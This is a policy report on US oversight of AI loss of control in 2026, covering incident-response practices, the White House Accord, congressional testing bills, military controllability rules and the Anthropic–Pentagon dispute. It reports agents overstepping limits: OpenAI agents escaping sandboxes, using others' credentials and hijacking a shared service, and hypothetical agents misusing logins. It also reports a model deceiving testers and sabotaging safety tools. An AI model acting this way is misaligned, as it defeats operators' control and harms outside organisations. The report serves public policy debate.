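|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and staff who are ready to respond | Agents turned a shared software service into a message board and a way onto the internet |
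| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, with monitors that are tested and secure | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence, and shutting down unwanted activity | Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day |
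| Report | Coordinating with those affected, notifying government and informing the public | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July |

Many of the detailed recommendations are ordinary security measures, such as limiting access and allowing connections only to approved addresses. Others are more specific to AI agents. Companies should restrict any channel through which an agent could copy its own model, limit communication between agents, and give agents clear boundaries for each task. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, as an intruder would.

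The agencies asked companies to run drills and to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents. They made notifying government a separate practice, which includes misalignment in official incident reporting. But the document creates no legal duty to report. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a repository and a web proxy on Hugging Face's site. Outsiders probably know who was behind this, and that agents took over OpenAI's software service in June, only because OpenAI later published its investigation.

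The agencies have also yet to agree on how to measure severity. They told companies to set their own criteria and scores, and listed severity scores as an area for future work. They said some of the practices may apply only to more serious incidents. Without a common scale, one company could treat an agent's brief access to the internet as an emergency while another recorded it as a minor fault, and nobody could reliably compare their figures or tell whether the problem was getting worse.

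A company also has no duty to find out why its model misbehaved. The practices do include analysing evidence. Besides restoring its sandbox, OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own report. The UK institute also followed its security review with an alignment investigation. But another company could fix the sandbox, leave the model unchanged, and later release it to customers with weaker sandboxes.

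### The White House Accord

Trump had already obtained a broader promise from the companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, for xAI, joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that it asks of companies developing the most advanced models:

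1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
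4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The first layer uses the word "alignment", which does not appear in the US institute's 2025 mandate. The wording about unintended access followed disclosures by three of the signatories. One of them, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

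At first the accord had no timetable. The White House task force responsible for it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, so an intelligence official now leads the government's discussions with companies about whether their models are aligned. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and settled the first dates (set out in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

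| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (a target, not a firm promise) |

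The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should monitor alignment "around critical areas" so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". This describes the Hugging Face incident well, but it less clearly covers an AI research assistant that uses only the files it has permission to edit and puts a subtle bug in a safety tool. The UK institute tests for that kind of sabotage. A company could include it under alignment, but an auditor working only from the statement might concentrate on break-ins.

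The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit, and those standards will be the companies' own. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If an auditor finds a serious weakness, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord gives no government body the power to require the fix.

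### Self-policing and its critics

The administration presents this restraint as a deliberate choice. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

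Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

OpenAI's conduct after 20 July is probably the best evidence for self-policing. The company published a detailed account of its mistakes, let outsiders examine the models' behaviour, and delayed valuable research. A legal duty to report might have produced a shorter document, written mainly by lawyers. Companies also have the records and specialists to investigate quickly, which the small US institute would find difficult.

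The evidence from before 20 July is much worse. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the victim, not OpenAI, revealed the attack. Basu noted that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but only if someone had passed them on. The accord also covers only six American companies, while OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

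CSIS had proposed a firmer approach a month before the accord. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) argued that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in both AI companies' security and government oversight of them. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy observatory, lists three proposals in its summary, also titled *Out of Bounds*: containment standards that government can enforce, mandatory reporting when an agent breaks out of a test, and stronger mandates for evaluating models.

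Compulsory incident reports, enforceable standards and a stronger evaluation mandate would each fill a gap in the federal documents that followed. Compulsory reports could have covered OpenAI's incidents in May and June, although the June takeover of its software service would have counted only if the law included breaches of a company's own systems. Enforceable standards could stop a company from restarting tests before it had repaired the sandbox. Neither reports nor standards would necessarily show why a model had tried to leave the sandbox, but a stronger evaluation mandate might, if it included tests of what models do without instructions as well as what they can do.

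At a CSIS discussion of the incident, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called the companies' voluntary reports "insufficient". Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, more insight into how companies use models internally, and a government response plan ready before the next incident. The power to investigate matters most for misalignment, because officials could then ask for the logs and reasoning that explain an agent's behaviour, even if the company wanted to close the case once its network was secure.

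The panel agenda in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* included possible abuse of a reporting system and legal protection for companies that meet agreed safety measures. A company that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit may search less thoroughly for incidents or define them narrowly. Some legal protection for prompt and honest reports could reduce that problem, but it would be hard to justify if it also protected a company that had ignored its own alarms for two months.

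## Bills in Congress on who should test for loss of control

In August 2026 a group of senators asked the Trump administration which agencies were responsible for evaluating the risks of AI models. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Gillibrand published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), listed seven bodies that might have a role and asked whether independent experts could take part.

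No law specifies who should test AI models for loss of control. Companies that show officials a model before release do so voluntarily, and in July the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing instead. Members of both parties have drafted bills on who should test and with what powers, but only some of the drafts mention loss of control.

### A testing programme in the Department of Energy

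Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and require their developers to take part.

The senators defined a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

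- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals different from those that people intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, since it covers misaligned systems that people can still switch off. It also covers ordinary malfunctions, such as the office agent deleting the wrong invoices, and hijacked agents, which NIST, NSA and CISA later excluded from their definition of a control incident. The breadth does little harm in a testing programme, since testers can record every failure and sort them afterwards. But the definition would be a bad one for a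 law that punished companies for each incident.

Hawley and Blumenthal defined "scheming behavior" separately, as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. They listed scheming and loss of control as "adverse AI incidents", along with weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market.

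The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would collect data on how likely these incidents are for each system, which neither the US institute's remit nor the NSA's classified benchmark requires. They would therefore need tests like the British institute's of what systems do without being instructed to, but the senators did not specify a method.

#### What developers would hand over

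A developer would have to give the department, on request, a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. This is far more than either AI institute can demand now. With the training data and weights, the British researchers could have investigated whether Anthropic's training caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

The duty would begin early, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run. The duty might therefore have covered the research prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, even though OpenAI never planned to release it. But OpenAI could have argued that the bill covers only systems developed "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

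#### The penalty and the missing pass mark

A company that refused to take part or released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The ban on release applies only to companies that do not cooperate, and it does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that handed over everything could legally release its model the day after receiving a report that the model deceived the testers in a third of the trials.

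Hawley and Blumenthal presented the programme as a way for Congress to gather evidence before it regulates. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing and monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill authorises no money for this work, which is a serious gap if the department is to open a new testing programme in three months.

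The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. A year later the sponsors were still asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their September letter to congressional leaders, in which they argued that the summer's incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

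### A statute for the US institute

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the US institute the legal basis it lacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The institute would stay inside NIST but be renamed again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress could give it up to $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation.

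Testing would remain voluntary. The bill's examples of what to evaluate are cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also lists seven threats that the director should help companies defend against, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, all of which involve an attacker or a data leak. Neither list includes loss of control or deception, although the director could evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and would support standards for reliability and interpretability. The bill would therefore allow the director to test for misalignment but not require it.

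The confidentiality rules would also limit the use of any findings. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The institute would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied, and no federal or state body could use that information to regulate the company. If the institute found that an unreleased model had sabotaged safety research, it could inform the National Security Council directly but might have to leave the most important evidence out of a public report.

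The rules may be needed to get companies to cooperate, since a company with no duty to share a model will share less if regulators can use the results against it. According to Transformer, the bill would let the institute continue its current work with more stability, which might help it attract staff. Lawmakers had tried to authorise more money, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million.

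Another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also put the institute into law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it with three colleagues in February 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would create testbeds at the national laboratories, but its testing standards would be voluntary too.

### Private auditors under government licence

On 4 June, two weeks before introducing the narrower bill, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have private auditors do most of the checking. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an auditor licensed by the US institute, which would receive the results. Roll Call reported that the auditor would check twice a year whether the company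 was following its published safety framework and whether that framework was adequate.

The draft covers loss of control in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, including by "evading control" of its developer or user. Companies would also have to manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight while they use it internally. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, though nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk that a model will evade control.

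Incident reports would have a lower threshold. A developer would have 15 days to tell the institute about a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a model, whatever the damage. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet against the rules. Under this draft, OpenAI might have had to report this by mid-June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the draft does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have decided that some forbidden connections did not count.

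A company that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, but Transformer noted that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

Although the draft focuses on audits, it would also support alignment research. It would authorise $100 million a year for the institute for three years and make American leadership in interpretability one of its purposes. The sponsors defined interpretability to include finding the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior", which fairly describes what the British researchers were doing when they replayed the attack by Mythos 5.

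Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Most of the opposition was to this provision. According to Transformer, it lost the draft the support of most Democrats and all but ended its chances in this Congress.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of it separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new bill keeps the independent audits and the transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee consider the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

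### Powers to stop a release

On 29 September 2026, while AI executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a tougher bill by unanimous consent. Unanimous consent avoids a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting, and Cruz did.

Under the bill described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Because the access deadline depends on a release date, the board might never have had access to OpenAI's prototype, but OpenAI would still have had to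 report incidents.

A bill text that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) posted in July proposed a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but it is less clear how much attention this board would pay to misalignment. The bill defined a frontier model by its performance, or potential performance, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. That definition covers a model's capabilities but not how likely the model is to use them unasked.

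Cruz said Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", which could mean courts or outside evaluators. He also wanted to deal with state laws and warned against legislating in haste, which was reasonable since the bill did not yet have a number. But Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really put safety ahead of their share price, and Cruz's objection did not answer that question.

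Other senators had been negotiating a bipartisan bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the day of Warner's attempt.

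Anthropic had written its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping a model. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one in Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on state laws.

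An imminent risk would be especially hard to prove in a case of misalignment, because most of the evidence comes from staged tests. The British institute's results for Mythos 5 are alarming, but a government lawyer would struggle to use them to prove that 50 people were about to die.

The table compares the main designs, including a framework that Cantwell published in October without a bill text.

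| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Is it compulsory? | Does it name misalignment or loss of control? | Can government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes | Yes, with definitions of loss of control and scheming | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | US institute, inside NIST | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Private auditors licensed by the US institute | Yes, for large developers | Yes, as "evading control" and "loss of control" | Not on an auditor's advice, though a court can order compliance |
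| Warner bill | New board in the Commerce Department | Yes, access 45 days before release | Reported terms cover "safety or security incidents" | Standards are enforceable; no separate veto reported |
| Anthropic draft | Outside evaluators, with the Commerce Department | Reports do not specify | Reports describe a threshold of harm | Yes, with proof to a court of imminent catastrophe |
| Cantwell framework | Government and third parties, using NIST standards | Yes | Yes, including escapes from test environments | Undecided |

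Any of these bills would need the president's signature. Solender reported that in mid-September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", while House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. A sponsor who wants the president to sign a bill therefore has a reason to write about security and leave out loss of control.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. The committee's job is to develop policy for the department's own use of AI, so it does not fill the gap in testing companies' models.

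### Energy, Commerce or outside testers

The Energy Department wanted a testing role well before the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Nextgov/FCW's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) reported that David Turk, then deputy secretary, told Congress the department could develop methods for assessing AI models and probing them for risks. He pointed out that the national laboratories already worked for many other agencies.

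The best argument for having the department do the testing is its access to secrets. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, and the law restricts much of that knowledge to the department and people it clears. The laboratories also have guarded buildings and computers where a company's weights would be safer than in an ordinary office. Some protection would be essential because, as the Congressional Research Service warned, collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

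The weapons laboratories also have decades of practice in assessing something they cannot fully test. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, they have used simulations and partial experiments to judge whether old warheads would still work. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control either, so testers have to reason from smaller experiments. Unlike a warhead, however, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested.

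These strengths matter most for weapons risks. Testing for sabotage requires alignment researchers rather than nuclear secrets, and most of those researchers work at AI companies, the two AI institutes and small research groups such as METR. Many have no American security clearance, and some are foreigners who would find it hard to get one. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would allow independent assessments, but only classified ones and only "to the extent feasible".

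Secrecy would also slow the research. When the British institute and Anthropic disagreed about how well aligned Anthropic's newer models were, other researchers could examine both sides' published evidence. If a classified programme had run those experiments, an error in the method could have lasted for years. Some secrecy helps, because models learn from public text and later models may more easily recognise a fully published scenario. The government therefore has a reason to keep some test scenarios private, but it could still publish its methods and general results.

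The Commerce Department has a conflict of interest, since its main mission is economic growth. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the US institute to the energy, defence or state departments for that reason. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the institute there would not remove the conflict. The institute also has the stronger claim to alignment expertise, since Paul Christiano is on its staff.

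The Energy Department's apparent advantage in legal power comes from the bill. Congress could give the US institute the same right to demand code, training data and weights, and let it borrow the laboratories' computers and cleared staff when a test requires them. Warner's bill shows that a Commerce body could have compulsory access. This arrangement would probably work better for misalignment than a classified programme, if the institute had the money to use its powers and the freedom to publish.

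Cantwell proposed a similar division of labour on 7 October. Her framework would have NIST set standards covering loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments", and would require continuous testing by both government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide said tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division matches where the expertise is now, but it could leave government dependent on contractors for the tests that involve no human adversary, unless the US institute kept enough specialists to check their work.

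A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits. It wanted models audited before companies deploy them internally as well as before public release. Internal deployment is when a misaligned model could first do damage.

Six days after releasing her framework, Cantwell presented part of it to the White House in a letter with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reproduces the letter, addressed to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic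 had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions.

Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration to make sure the US institute, the Energy Department and the national laboratories could test advanced models independently, with qualified outside testers adding to their work. They also wanted the institute to have the money and technical expertise to keep up with new models. The administration could do much of this without a new law, but a letter cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The senators said the tests should find "serious national security risks". Officials could satisfy that request with more tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, without examining why so many models had left their sandboxes.

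## Controllable AI as a requirement for military use

Armed forces have reason to want aligned AI regardless of what Congress requires or whether any theory of AI catastrophe is right, because a commander cannot rely on a system that may not follow orders. Suppose a headquarters tells an AI agent to get fuel to a forward unit by dawn. The roads are full, so the agent uses a transport officer's login to cancel a medical convoy and free a lane. The fuel arrives, but nobody approved the cancellation, and the officer in charge will probably plan the next delivery by hand.

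In this argument, alignment is part of performance, like range or accuracy. Officials who accept the argument don't have to choose between safety and military strength. It still applies in an arms race, because a drone that ignores a recall order gives little advantage to the side that launched it.

The weakness of the argument that military use requires controllable AI is that armies have always used weapons that sometimes fail. A commander who is losing may accept an agent that exceeds its orders once in a hundred missions. Militaries need enough control to make a system useful, and they may accept less when a war seems urgent.

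### From "governable" to "controllable"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which was that systems should be "governable". This principle committed the department to building AI that does its intended job, and to being able to detect unintended consequences and switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It applied whatever the cause of the behavior, so it covered misalignment as well as malfunction.

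The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is older and more specific. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. That is a good rule for any agent that meets an obstacle, but OpenAI changed its training to reward similar behavior only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

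But the directive is about weapons, so it would not cover the agent that planned the fuel delivery. It also excludes cyber tools, so it would not apply to a military hacking agent that attacked the wrong network. Its central term, "autonomous weapons," is also disputed. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what it means.

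President Trump set a broader requirement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each word, and the office agent that used an administrator's password would do well on some of the definitions.

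| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, in brief | How the office agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Well, since it installed every update |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Well, since it got past the three locked machines |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Doubtful, since it pursued the objective but ignored limits its staff took for granted |
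| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it | Well at first, badly once it had opened a second account |

A buyer who tested only for reliability and robustness might prefer this agent to one that stopped and reported the problem. Steerability is the closest of the four to what alignment researchers study, because it concerns a system's internal behaviour as well as its results. The memorandum defines incident response much more narrowly, to cover degraded performance and lost data, including malfunctions and attacks. This definition does not clearly cover an agent that performs very well at a task nobody ordered.

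Trump also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the autonomous weapons directive, and ordered a review every year after that.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Five months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set different priorities in his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's other name for the Defense Department. He told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If this refers to the alignment of AI models, he was conceding that the department will field systems that may not do what it intends.

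Hegseth's sentence about "imperfect alignment" is weak evidence that the Pentagon knowingly accepted misaligned AI. He did not define alignment, and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that match other policies. The passage is about how quickly the department adopts new technology, so the phrase could refer to offices that have not yet agreed on a plan.

His practical instructions are clearer. He wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He named testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The autonomous weapons directive is a department policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

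Thirty days is very little time to find out how an agent behaves when nobody is directing it. OpenAI needed more than two months to understand what its own agents were doing with a shared software service. One of Hegseth's seven leading projects was to develop agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another would give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

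Trump ordered agencies to bring their policies into line with NSPM-11, which ranks above Hegseth's memo, but he also told them to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Small Wars Journal noted that he had kept his predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties while dropping several layers of review before deployment. Agencies therefore had less time, and fewer mandatory reviews, to check that systems met the requirement to be controllable.

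### Contracts, tests and research

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* told clients to expect contract clauses ensuring that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military relies on. Suppliers may still change a system with the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

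These clauses protect the military from its supplier, but they may make it harder to deal with a misaligned model. If a model began misbehaving for many customers at once, its developer might want to shut it down remotely. It is reasonable for an army to forbid this, because a supplier with that power could disable the model in the middle of a battle. But officers then have to notice the problem and stop the system themselves, even though most of the people who understand the model work for the developer.

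The other main tool is testing before deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this process for Anthropic's Claude. Before each new version went into operational use, cloud companies and the department tested its security and evaluated it independently. They gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with that of baseline models and with human responses. Anthropic did not supervise the tests and only responded to feedback and requests.

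Such tests are good at finding a model that gives bad answers to ordinary military questions, but they are less likely to expose one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

NSPM-11 gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if there is money for one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this with President Biden's approach, under which companies volunteered their models for testing through NIST. The new policy moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract, which gives suppliers that want the contract a stronger reason to cooperate than voluntary testing did.

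Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on all four properties. The Pentagon has funded similar work before. From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its agency for high-risk research, ran a programme called Explainable AI. The programme aimed to build systems that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy, so that users would know when to trust them. Research teams built systems for tasks such as analysing images and tested the explanations on people.

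The results were mixed. Users preferred systems that explained themselves, and explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but the effort of following them could make people worse at the task. DARPA wanted to help soldiers decide whether to believe an answer, which is a different problem from detecting whether a system is concealing an aim. An explanation can also sound sincere but be wrong, as when Mythos 5 explained why it thought its target was simulated.

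### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed which of them could set limits on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

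This time the supplier, Anthropic, made the argument from military need as part of its case. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic had other objections to surveillance that a better model would not have resolved. It believed that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that abandoning its limits would contradict its values.

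The department answered that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a later memo that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He also said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits.

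Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the democratic version of this argument, saying that officials accountable to the public should define the terms of war and that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He did so in early March under two laws.

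Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared, because it could not see the department's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once it was on military systems. The government did not dispute this in the California case. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

#### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of the company. The judge also found it hard to reconcile the alleged danger with the government's continuing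 talks about using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case depended on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good motives were irrelevant, and so was Anthropic's lack of a kill switch, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot use old versions forever.

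Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list with words such as "sabotage", should mean something deceptive, and that an honest restriction in a contract did not qualify. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in a brief listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

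The majority's reasoning is awkward for alignment research because developers use training to make models safer, including by teaching them to refuse some requests. If training counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, a company could become a security risk by teaching a model to refuse certain military tasks, even if it tells the Pentagon exactly what it has done.

At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had gone further, suggesting that the unpredictability of AI, together with distrust of the vendor, could be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said. That is close to treating misalignment as a security risk even when no adversary is involved. But the concern would apply equally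 to whichever model replaced Claude, so it cannot explain why the department excluded only one company.

The appeal ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major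 cases since 2018.

### Obedience and other people's safety

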